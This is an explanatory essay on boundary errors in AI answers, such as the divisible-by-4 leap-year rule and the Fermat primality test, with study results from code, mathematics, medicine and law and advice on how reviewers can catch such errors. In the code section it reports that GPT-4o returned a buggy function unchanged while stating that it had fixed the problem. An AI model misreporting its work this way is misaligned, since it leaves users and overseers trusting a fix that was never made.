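# Edge-case detection: judging AI answers that are right in general and wrong at the boundaries

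## What a boundary error is and why ordinary checks miss it

When a reviewer judges whether an AI answer is correct, edge-case detection means finding the cases where a mostly correct answer is wrong. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often give a rule or method that works in ordinary cases but fails when a condition changes, such as when a list is empty or a patient has weak kidneys. Mathematicians and software testers looked for such failures long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary below comes from them.

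### One rule and its exceptions

Suppose someone asks a model how to tell whether a year is a leap year, and it replies, "A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4." That rule works for 2024 and 2027 but fails for 1900. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* states that in the Gregorian calendar, the civil calendar in use today, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. So 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 have 365 days, while 1600, 2000 and 2400 have 366.

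The core of an answer is the part that is right for ordinary cases, which here are the years that don't end in 00. A boundary is a place where a condition changes and the right answer changes with it. The leap-year rule has one boundary at the century years and another, within those, at the years divisible by 400. An edge case is a case at or beyond a boundary, such as 1900. A boundary error is an answer that has a correct core but is wrong for some of the cases in its scope, or doesn't address them when it needs to.

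Scope is the set of cases an answer covers, either by its own words or because of what the question asked. "A year" without a restriction covers every year, including 1900. If the question were "Is 2028 a leap year?", an answer of just "yes" would cover only 2028 and be right. If the answer added "because every year divisible by 4 is one", it would again cover all years, and the reason would be wrong for years such as 1900 even though the "yes" is right.

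A counterexample is a case within an answer's scope for which the answer is wrong. The year 1900 is enough to refute the rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year. But a single counterexample doesn't show where the boundary is. Someone who knew only about 1900 might conclude that no century year is a leap year, and would then be wrong about 2000.

The last term is the hidden condition, which must hold for the answer to be right but which the answer does not state. Gregory Currie describes a closely related idea in explaining Imre Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics. If a counterexample refutes a theorem but none of the premises stated in its proof, the proof must also depend on an unstated premise, or "hidden lemma". The repair is to add that premise to the theorem as a condition. In symbols, the conjecture ∀x(Px → Qx), "everything that is P is also Q", becomes ∀x(P′x → Qx), where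 P′ includes the premises of the proof. The same repair turns the leap-year rule into "a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 and is not a century year". This is true without exception, but it is narrower than the original because it does not cover 2000.

A second hidden condition, the calendar in use, is easier to overlook. The calendar that Julius Caesar introduced in 46 B.C. had a leap day every fourth year, with no exceptions, and Pope Gregory XIII replaced it only in 1582. A historian dating a letter from 1500 would therefore get the right answer from the simple rule but not from the "full" one, because 1500 had a February 29. Hardly any useful answer lists everything it depends on, so a reviewer who objects to every unstated condition will reject nearly every answer. The conditions that matter are those that can fail within the scope.

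### What random checks achieve

The Gregorian calendar has 97 leap days in each 400-year cycle. The simple rule that every fourth year is a leap year gives 100. It is therefore wrong for 3 years in every 400 (2100, 2200 and 2300 in the present cycle) and right for the other 99.25%.

Now let a reviewer test the rule by drawing years at random from the cycle and looking each one up. Each draw has a 0.9925 chance of agreeing with the rule. The chance that fifty independent draws all agree is 0.9925 to the power 50, or 0.686. So about 69% of the time the reviewer looks up fifty years, finds nothing wrong and passes a false rule. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one exception, the number of draws n must satisfy

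1 − 0.9925ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9925 ≈ 397.9,

which means 398 draws, about as many as there are years in the cycle. (These draws allow repeats. A reviewer who never looks up the same year twice needs 253, still well over half the cycle.)

If n checks find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The same rule applies to checks on reviewers. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI answers about the European Union's AI Act with an AI critic, a language model used to find errors in another model's answers or grade them. A human reviewer then checked 50 of the critic's decisions and agreed with all of them. If those 50 were a fair random sample, the true disagreement rate could still be nearly 6%. The perfect score was also partly luck. In two of the 50 cases, the critic's three repeated runs had not all agreed. If the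 sample had included the run that differed from the other two in both cases, agreement would have been 48 out of 50.

People checking by hand are, if anything, less likely to find the error than random draws are. Someone checking the leap-year rule will try this year, a birth year, perhaps the next few Olympic years. The simple divisible-by-4 rule has no exceptions from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is divisible by 400. A reviewer who checks only years within living memory will therefore never find the error. Even one who tries a century year will be falsely reassured if that year is 2000. Checking 1800, 1900, 2000 and 2100 together reveals the error immediately.

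Spreading the checks out evenly does little by itself. Software testers have studied this as partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and samples from each. *STADS* (2018), a paper on the statistics of software testing, recounts that Duran and Ntafos compared the method with purely random testing, and that Hamlet and Taylor repeated their experiments and confirmed that the two find very similar numbers of errors. Weyuker and Jeng then found that the effectiveness of partition testing varies with the failure rate inside each group. The leap-year rule shows why. If we divide the 400 years into fifty blocks of eight consecutive years and draw one year from each, the three exceptions fall in three different blocks, and the chance of missing all of them is (7/8)³, or 67%, hardly better than before. If we instead group the years by whether they end in 00, a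 single draw from the century years has a three in four chance of finding an exception. The grouping helps only if it follows the boundary, so reviewers have to choose their cases deliberately.

A long run of successes can also convince people of a rule that has exceptions. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a classroom where pupils notice that V − E + F = 2 for the regular polyhedra, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. They test the formula on other solids in many different ways and it holds. One pupil declares that, with so many cases established, "there can be no doubt that it holds good for any solid." But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Testing more prisms and pyramids would never have revealed this exception. Software test suites have the same weakness. *Probe to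 Generate* (2026) makes small behaviour-changing edits to correct bug fixes and keeps the altered versions that still pass every original test.

A failure that is rare per check can also be common in use. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of the Linux kernel, the central part of an operating system, which had about a billion running copies in 2013. With that many copies, a bug that one machine would meet once in a million years occurs somewhere almost three times a day.

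### Other ways for an answer to be wrong

Not every bad answer contains a boundary error, and the differences matter because different checks find them. Here are four replies to the question of how to recognise a leap year:

| Reply | What it is |
|---|---|
| "A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 5." | Wrong at the core |
| "If it is divisible by 4, except for century years not divisible by 400, as the Lisbon Calendar Congress of 1609 decided." | Right rule, invented fact: there was no such congress |
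| "If it is divisible by 4." | Boundary error |
| "From 1901 to 2099, if it is divisible by 4." | Correct, with its limits stated |

Ordinary checks work well on the first reply. Its divisible-by-5 rule is wrong for 143 of the 400 years, so checking ten random years will expose it about 99% of the time. Answers that get the core wrong can still be long and fluent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes AI attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, marked by a committee of experienced members and judges. The committee found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure in the AI-written judgments, and the longest, at over 3,500 words, also cited provisions that do not exist.

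A reviewer can catch invented facts, like those provisions or the congress in the table, by looking them up and finding nothing. Looking things up works much less well against a boundary error, because the simple version of a rule may well be in print. A reviewer who searches for "leap year divisible by 4" can find plenty of apparent support.

The fourth reply in the table uses the same divisibility test as the third but should pass, because it covers fewer years and is right about all of them. The British statute that adopted the Gregorian calendar, reprinted in New Zealand Legislation's *Calendar (New Style) Act 1751* (2007), sets out the limits of the rule more thoroughly. It names 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300 as common years, along with every other hundredth year except each fourth one, starting with 2000. Experts seem to value stated limits in AI answers too. In *An Expert Schema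 for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of specialists judging AI answers about scholarly papers, most of them preferred an admitted limit to an attempt that might be unreliable. But a vague caveat such as "Leap-year rules can vary, so check with an expert" shouldn't earn credit, because it doesn't tell the reader where the boundary is.

### Wrong statements and silence

A boundary error can be a false statement about an edge case or a failure to mention one. Excel's treatment of 1900 as a leap year is a well-known example of the first kind. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, Excel copied the assumption from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, for compatibility, so its WEEKDAY function returns wrong values for dates before March 1, 1900. Excel handles all other century years correctly, so a tester who tried 2100 would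 have missed the error.

A boundary error can be an omission. The reply "Leap years come every four years: 2024, 2028, 2032" doesn't mention century years. That is fine for someone planning a sports calendar for the next decade, but it is a boundary error for a programmer who asked for a rule to build into date software, because that rule has to cover century years. Omissions are usually harder to catch than false statements, because a reviewer has to have the missing case in mind already. Readers do sometimes sense that something is missing. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), participants who rated AI-written explanations of software boundaries found them generally correct, but omissions and ambiguous phrasing lowered their confidence, and they wanted the thresholds spelled out.

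Leaving a case out works differently in code, because a program does something with every input, whether or not its author thought about it. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) shows a small function that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from a one-line request to turn "a-b" into the list of whole numbers from a to b, and a bare "n" into a list containing only n. The function strips stray spaces and rejects a reversed range such as "5-1" with a clear message. It crashes with an obscure message on an empty string or "1-2-3", and it also crashes on "-3-5".

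These failures are not equally serious. "1-2-3" is arguably nonsense for which any error message is good enough, whereas "-3-5" is a sensible range from minus three to five. However, the model had flagged that it did not handle negative numbers, but it had not mentioned the other two limits. Every model that Haeri and Ghelichi tried left omissions of this kind, and current models also make boundary errors well outside programming.

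### Who reviews AI answers, and how to measure a reviewer

Companies that develop models pay specialists to grade or correct answers, then use the results as training data. A boundary error the specialists miss can end up as an example of a good answer. Other reviewers write reference answers or check the grading for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. By far the largest group must be people who use AI in their own work and have to decide whether to rely on its answers.

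Programmers are the best surveyed of these. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question on trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Trusting output that is easy to verify can let boundary errors through. The leap-year rule, for example, is very easy to verify, and it passes an easy check. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that 66% of respondents to the previous year's survey named "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a problem. That phrase covers more than boundary errors, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how often developers meet them.

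Reviewers who grade answers in bulk usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria each answer must meet. If the criteria cover only typical cases, the simple leap-year rule gets full marks. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading by AI critics, includes ten to twenty borderline samples as a stress test, among them answers that are "mostly correct with one subtle error" and sound advice for the wrong jurisdiction.

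A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong answers, or of known errors, that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers the reviewer flags as wrong. Haeri and Ghelichi use both rates to score automatic tests. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The reviewer who looks up fifty random years never raises a false alarm, but has a catch rate of 31% on the rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4.

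## The boundary errors AI answers make in code, mathematics, medicine and law

To choose test cases deliberately, a reviewer needs to know where boundaries usually lie. The table below lists the main kinds of boundary in four fields. Each answer in it is right in general, and the last column gives a case it gets wrong.

| Field | Kind | Answer | Case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Empty input | "To average a list, divide its sum by its length." | A list with nothing in it |
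| Code | Invalid input | "To read someone's age from a form, convert the text to a number." | "−7" |
| Code | Extreme input | "The midpoint of two numbers is their sum divided by two." | Numbers so large that the sum overflows |
| Mathematics | Dropped hypothesis | "If ab = ac, then b = c." | a = 0 |
| Mathematics | Missing case | "The square root of x² is x." | x = −3 |
| Mathematics | Degenerate object | "Exactly one circle passes through any three points." | Three points on a line |
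| Medicine | Omitted test | "Treat iron-deficiency anaemia with iron tablets." | A man of 65, who also needs tests for bleeding in the gut |
| Medicine | Contraindication | "Take ibuprofen for back pain." | Someone with weak kidneys |
| Medicine | Patient group | "A resting pulse of 60 to 100 is normal." | A newborn baby with a pulse of 70 |
| Law | Exception | "A spoken contract is binding." | A sale of land in England |
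| Law | Jurisdiction | "Britain's drink-drive limit is 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood." | A driver in Scotland, where it is 50 mg |
| Law | Date of effect | "The UK's standard rate of VAT is 20%." | An invoice from 2010 |

It is harder to say how often AI models make such errors, because few studies count them separately. Most count a broader category that includes them, such as omissions or failed proofs.

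### Code

Haeri and Ghelichi asked models, in a sentence or two of plain language, to write small Python functions, then ran the code against hidden tests. One request was for a function, split_money, that divides a sum of money into n nearly equal parts. The model's function divides the total by n, rounds down, and gives the leftover cents to the first few people. For 1,000 cents and three people, it correctly returns 334, 333 and 333.

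If n is zero or less, the function returns an empty list, but the hidden specification requires an error message. The parts should add up to the total, and an empty list adds up to zero, so splitting 10 cents among zero people loses the 10 cents without a warning. The model didn't simply overlook this case, since the function has a separate line for it, but that line does the wrong thing.

Another request was for paginate, a function that returns one page of a long list, counting pages from 1. The model's code calculates the page's starting position as (page − 1) × page size and returns the items from there. It is right for every real page, including a short last one, but it doesn't check that the page number is at least 1. For page 0 of a three-item list, with two items per page, it returns an empty list. That is also the correct result for a page past the end, so the calling program can't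 distinguish a bad request from the end of the list.

Page −1 is worse because Python counts negative positions backwards from the end of a list. With ten items and two per page, the function returns the seventh and eighth items as if they were page −1.

Two more functions in the set fail in the same way. One is supposed to force a number into a given range, but if the lower limit is 10 and the upper limit is 0, it turns 5 into 10 without raising an error. The other is supposed to shorten a text to a maximum length, but if the maximum is zero, it returns a text as long as the original, with an ellipsis in place of the last character.

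On eight functions of this kind, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got 38% of first drafts fully correct, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 got 54%. Over three drafts of each function, the two smaller models always got the same three functions right and the same five wrong, so asking them again would not have helped. Models from other companies made such errors too, and on a set of twelve functions, half of the drafts from GPT-5.3-codex and two thirds of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash had bugs.

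These figures measure boundary errors directly, but on tasks that Haeri and Ghelichi designed to provoke them. The errors nearly disappeared when the request was clear and the difficulty lay in the algorithm. The Claude models wrote 45 valid drafts for eight such tasks, including a leap-year test, and none had a bug. On 24 problems from HumanEval, a public set of well-specified programming exercises, 6% of drafts from five models were wrong, mostly because of ordinary logic errors. The 38% is therefore closer to what a reviewer should expect when a short request doesn't mention invalid input than to the error rate of AI code in general.

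I think the split_money answer is clearly wrong, even though nobody specified how to handle this case, because money goes missing. The case against the function with the reversed range is weaker, since some programmers would accept any result.

C programs have another common boundary, a pointer that points to nothing. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, gave three models 212 small changes to make in eight open-source projects. In the code that compiled, an automatic checker found between 9 and 18 places per model where the program might follow such a pointer and crash. One task was to repair this kind of bug in a lookup table where a key could be empty. GPT-4o returned the function unchanged, with a statement that it had fixed the problem. GPT-4o is now an old model, though, and the other two were small.

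#### Tests that let wrong fixes through

*Probe to Generate* shows how much room there is for boundary errors in larger programs. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An AI agent proposes a fix for each bug, and the fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. For 385 of the 500 reports (77%), at least one deliberately altered fix still passed every test.

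Two of the authors then examined 77 of those reports by hand to see what the tests had missed:

| Gap in the tests | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 55.8% | A fix had to handle every security setting for a database connection, and the test tried one |
| A path through the code not tried | 19.5% | The test covered a custom option but not the default |
| Output checked too loosely | 16.9% | The test compared a list's contents but not the type of object returned |
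| Unrealistic surroundings | 7.8% | The test assumed that the computer had no database password already set |

The 77% measures the tests. It doesn't show how often AI agents write wrong fixes, because GPT-5-mini and a set of mechanical edits produced these variants on purpose. The study measured that separately by running 1,014 newly generated tests on fixes that ten leading agents had already submitted. The agents' success rates fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. About one in twelve of the fixes that had counted as correct, 329 in all, now failed. The true number is probably higher, since the extra tests covered only 211 of the 500 reports.

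Roughly half of those failures look like boundary errors. In a sample of 66, 36 fixes failed because the new tests used an input that the old ones hadn't. One was a fix to the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The original test used numbers that gave the same result whether the code rounded them or cut off the decimals. Most of the other failures were incomplete repairs, in which the agent changed one function and left another that depended on it broken.

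#### An earlier count

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted 333 faulty pieces of Python by type of bug. They put 15.27% under "missing corner case", their term for code that works except in a few overlooked cases. Only misreadings of the request were more common. In one example, the model had to write code to check whether a name refers to the computer the program is running on. Its code recognised "localhost" and two standard addresses but not the computer's own name.

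That is a direct count of boundary errors, but only as a share of all bugs. It was measured on CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, so it is not a reliable figure for current models.

### Mathematics

A dropped hypothesis is easy to see in symbols. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a study of how models translate ordinary statements into formal logic, defines an error called "dropped antecedent", in which the model writes ∀x Q(x) instead of ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)). "Everything that is P is also Q" becomes "everything is Q". The same error is harder to see in a long proof, because the missing condition may matter in only one step. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and AI grading of university-level proofs, includes a real case in which proofs about plane graphs never assume that the graph is connected.

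An AI proof can also go wrong by adding a hidden condition. If a theorem covers all triangles but the proof assumes, without stating it, that no angle exceeds 90 degrees, the theorem remains unproved even if every step is valid. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls a pattern of this sort "premise smuggling", though its experiment covered only eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

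*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) has the most useful list for a reviewer. It treats missing edge cases, overgeneralisation, unsupported extra assumptions and ignored constraints as separate errors, and it allows for several in one proof. A reviewer who finds a missing case early in a proof therefore still has reason to read on, because the proof may also ignore a constraint that the next draft would need to address.

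Figures for whole proofs are easier to find than figures for boundary errors. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, human experts accepted 81% of GPT-5's graduate-level proofs and fewer than a third of those from each of the other models compared. GPT-5's failed proofs contain errors of every kind, from dropped hypotheses to bad algebra, so only some of them are boundary errors. Boundary errors are hard to count partly because a proof that fails for one degenerate object is a failed proof, and a grader who records only "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't separate it from proofs that fail more broadly.

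### Medicine

Boundaries in medicine often depend on degree. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma. Five days after a dose of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, she had a severe infusion reaction with unstable blood pressure. She has recovered and wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is in two weeks.

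Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the patient her next dose, with drugs beforehand to dampen a reaction, a slower drip and close monitoring. Those precautions are sensible after a mild reaction, but hers was grade 3, and the guidance is to stop at grade 3 or above. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, talking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, with desensitisation attempted only where intensive care is available. Someone who knew how doctors generally handle infusion reactions, but not where the cut-off lies, might well find the Gemini answer careful and thorough.

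The case comes from NOHARM, a benchmark built on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. It has 100 cases across ten specialties, plus ten variants of each, for 1,100 tasks. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a blood count or prescribing a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action on a scale that combines benefit with possible harm, giving 12,747 ratings. An error counts as severe only if all three gave the action the most extreme score, as something the doctor either must do or must not do.

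The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

That is a strong reason to check what a medical answer leaves out, but it isn't a rate of boundary errors, because an omission can also be an error in the general case, such as forgetting a test that every patient with the complaint needs. The grading was also strict. The AI grader often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked.

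The variants reveal a different weakness. Each one changes a detail, such as an item in the patient's history, that doesn't affect the right advice, yet every model did worse on them. So if a reviewer changes a detail and the advice changes, the reviewer has not necessarily found a boundary, because the model may have reacted to something irrelevant.

#### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have much less space for an answer. In January 2026 Google removed them for two searches about the normal range of liver blood tests. Gizmodo, citing The Guardian, reported that the summaries gave "masses of numbers" without accounting for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Some experts feared that a person with liver disease might wrongly think a result was normal and delay further care. The British Liver Trust (2026), which had challenged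 the summaries with other health organisations, welcomed the change as a first step.

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues ran a much larger check, reported in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They put 3,611 health questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors for the other 11%.

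Missing content is a broader category than boundary errors. Length also matters, because the overviews averaged 283 words and the physicians had written their criteria for somewhat longer answers.

For 2,065 of the questions with an overview, the physicians in the same study had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer might make. An example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Monitoring is the right idea, and the interval may suit other drugs, but waiting two weeks could be dangerous with this one. Of these overviews, 22.2% made at least one such claim.

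A general check for factual errors mostly missed the specific claims that physicians had warned about. Where the criteria included such a check, 93.4% of the overviews passed it, but 28% of those that passed contained at least one of these claims. Asking whether an overview recommends two-weekly monitoring for a particular drug is a much stronger test than asking whether anything in it is false.

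### Law

Legal rules have exceptions, apply only in certain places and change over time, and AI answers go wrong on all three. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents working with Chinese law, defines one error that closely matches a boundary error over an exception. It applies when an exception decides the case, the model leaves it out entirely and the final answer is wrong as a result. An answer that mentions some of the relevant exceptions does not get this label, so a count based on it would miss wrong answers that look more careful.

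Legal questions often leave out the jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. The bad answer gives one deadline as if it applied everywhere, while the good one explains that deadlines and remedies depend on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum. A flat refusal to discuss housing law also fails, because it gives the tenant nothing to act on.

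*Thomson* (2026), a report on training an AI model, includes a test of whether models notice when a question leaves out facts that affect the answer. One question describes a goat that injured two farmhands but doesn't say which state's law applies or who owns the goat. A model gets credit if it names the missing facts, asks for them, or explains how the answer depends on them.

Errors about dates are harder to catch, because the outdated rule was once the law and a search will confirm that it exists. The *Thomson* report has 401 scenarios built around court decisions that later courts overruled. In the more demanding version, the user tells the model to summarise the case and draft a paragraph for a legal argument, without asking for advice. The model should decline or explain that the case was overruled. A reviewer who compares the paragraph only with the text of the old decision will find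 nothing wrong.

#### What expert graders found

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) analyses legal experts' comments on 104 AI answers, including some from OpenAI's o3. When the prompt contained sample answers, the experts complained of missing or incorrect statutes in 11 of 32 answers. When the prompt also contained the correct statutes, they made this complaint about 6 of 36.

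Complaints about how the answers applied the law to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. Putting the right rule in the prompt did little to help the models judge whether the facts met its conditions, the step where legal boundary errors usually happen. But the numbers are small, and "weak application" can also mean a thin argument for the right conclusion.

*LegalScope* (2026) compares 28 groups of models on Chinese law. The models' wrong answers cite plausible rules in fluent prose but apply a rule too broadly, omit a condition or rely on facts that weren't in the question. Only the first two are boundary errors.

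Two practising lawyers scored 280 of the answers to questions from real cases, without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement on whether an answer had identified the relevant constraints was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. So even experts disagree fairly often about whether a legal answer has dealt with a condition properly, and any error rate in this field depends partly on who graded the answers.

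Some legal answers fail on basic law rather than at a boundary. In the Polish exam described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the committee gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions but high marks for style. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found answers on Indian law that left out the controlling precedent. A reviewer should rule out these failures first, because there's little point in checking the exceptions to a rule that doesn't apply.

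### Whether newer models make fewer boundary errors

Stronger models seem to make fewer boundary errors, at least in code. Opus 4.8 wrote more correct first drafts than the smaller Claude models. *Probe to Generate* put ten agents through extra tests, which rejected some fixes that had counted as correct. The two agents running on Claude 4.5 Opus each lost 21 such fixes, the fewest of the ten, and the worst-hit agent lost 45.

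But progress is uneven. Haeri and Ghelichi held back four functions for a later test, and every Claude model left out a required check on all four. Their study also compares larger models with smaller ones from the same period, rather than older models with newer ones. The code and NOHARM results all predate autumn 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

In the 2024 study by Tambon and colleagues, missing corner cases made up 5.58% of the bugs from CodeGen, 19.86% of those from PanGu-Coder and 23.53% of those from Codex, the strongest of the three. Codex did not necessarily make more boundary errors. If one model writes 100 bugs, 10 of them at boundaries, and a better one writes 40 bugs, 8 of them at boundaries, the share doubles from 10% to 20% even though the number falls. The figures suggest that as models stop misreading requests, a larger share of a reviewer's work lies at the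 boundaries.

In formal proofs, the first error a stronger model makes is more likely to concern logic or meaning than notation, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

Medicine is an exception to this pattern. In NOHARM, omissions made up a larger share of the severe errors of weaker systems than of stronger ones. A better medical model therefore leaves less out, and a reviewer who checks only for omissions may miss a larger share of its severe errors.

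The errors of stronger models may also be harder to find. Haeri and Ghelichi had Sonnet 4.6 write tests with a general instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. Those tests caught 11 of 15 faulty drafts from Haiku, 7 of 15 from Sonnet and 2 of 11 from Opus. These numbers are small, and the result isn't very stable. When the researchers repeated the exercise through a different interface, with the same model writing the tests, the tests caught all 30 of the faulty Haiku and Sonnet drafts.

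## Why finding them takes knowledge of the field

Telling a reviewer to check the edge cases only helps if the reviewer knows what they are, and an AI answer rarely lists them. Someone who knows the field can supply them from memory. They know which conditions a rule depends on, which exceptions people have found, where the rule has caused trouble, and which of these cases the person asking is likely to meet. A well-known test for prime numbers involves all four kinds of knowledge.

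### The Fermat test

A programmer asks a model for a fast way to tell whether a large number n is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. The model replies, "Pick a few numbers a between 1 and n. For each one, divide aⁿ⁻¹ by n. If the remainder is 1 every time, n is prime."

This is the Fermat test, and the numbers a are its bases. With base 2 and n = 7, 2⁶ is 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1, so the remainder is 1 and 7 passes, as a prime should. For n = 9, 2⁸ is 256, which is 28 × 9 + 4, so the remainder is 4 and 9 can't be prime. The test is fast because a computer can compute the power by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder at each step. A 300-digit number needs about a thousand squarings, whereas trying every possible divisor would take far longer than the age of the universe.

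But the test goes wrong for 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. With base 2, we need the remainder of 2⁵⁶⁰ on division by 561, and we can work it out one factor at a time:

- 2² = 4 = 3 + 1, and 560 = 2 × 280, so 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3.
- 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 93 × 11 + 1, and 560 = 10 × 56, so it leaves remainder 1 on division by 11.
- 2⁸ = 256 = 15 × 17 + 1, and 560 = 8 × 70, so it leaves remainder 1 on division by 17.

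That makes 2⁵⁶⁰ − 1 a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 passes as a prime.

Nearly the same argument works for other bases. Fermat's little theorem, the result behind the test, states that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. So if a shares no factor with 561, then a² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ on division by 11, and a¹⁶ on division by 17. 561 passes for every such base because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Mathematicians call a non-prime with this property a Carmichael number. Pinch's *The Carmichael numbers up to 10^18* gives the general rule that a Carmichael number N has at least three prime factors, none repeated, and that p − 1 divides N − 1 for each prime factor p.

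Trying more bases is a natural precaution, and it often works. *Fermat's Test* gives the example of 1387, which passes with base 2 but fails with base 3, leaving remainder 875. A Carmichael number, however, keeps passing until a base shares a factor with it, as *Finding primes & proving primality* explains. Base 3 shares a factor with 561, so it exposes that number immediately. But Pinch also gives 804,230,935,331,967,001, whose smallest prime factor is 891,001. Only about one base in 310,000 shares a factor with that number, so a programmer who tried a thousand random bases would have a 99.7% chance of calling it prime.

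Pinch counts 43 Carmichael numbers below one million. A reviewer who tries the model's rule on fifty random numbers in that range has about a 0.2% chance of including one, and would need about 70,000 numbers for a 95% chance. A number theorist doesn't have to search, because Carmichael numbers are the standard reason passing the Fermat test doesn't prove that a number is prime.

The number theorist also knows why the rule fails. By Fermat's theorem, a prime gives a remainder of 1, but the model's answer assumes the converse, that a remainder of 1 means the number is prime. The mistake is familiar in programming too. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses the Fermat test as its example of an algorithm that is efficient but wrong.

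A known repair, the Miller–Rabin test, also checks the steps just before the end of the calculation. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67. So the square of 67 leaves remainder 1 (it is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1). If n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1, so 561 can't be prime. No Carmichael number passes the Miller–Rabin test for every base.

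Whether any of this affects the programmer depends on where the numbers come from. According to a footnote from a classic programming textbook, quoted in the blog post *mathematics and engineering*, a very large number chosen at random is less likely to fool the test than cosmic radiation is to cause a computer error. But someone who lists all primes below a million will meet all 43 Carmichael numbers in that range, and someone who checks numbers sent in by strangers may get one built to fool the test. Whenever 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. For example, k = 1 gives 1,729.

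### How experts organise problems, and when to trust their intuition

Psychologists have studied how experts see such things quickly. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or sloping planes, while the PhD students grouped them by the principle that solved them, such as conservation of energy. When the researchers asked people to explain their categories, the experts were also more likely to state the conditions for using a principle.

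If reviewing works the same way, a novice sees the Fermat answer as being about large powers, while a mathematician sees that it uses a theorem backwards. The mathematician will then recognise the same fault in an answer that looks different, such as "To find the minimum of a function, find where its derivative is zero." The derivative of x³ is zero at x = 0, but x³ has no minimum there.

This kind of recognition feels like intuition, and it isn't always right. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who judge well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the field is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Chess meets both requirements, but picking stocks doesn't.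 Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

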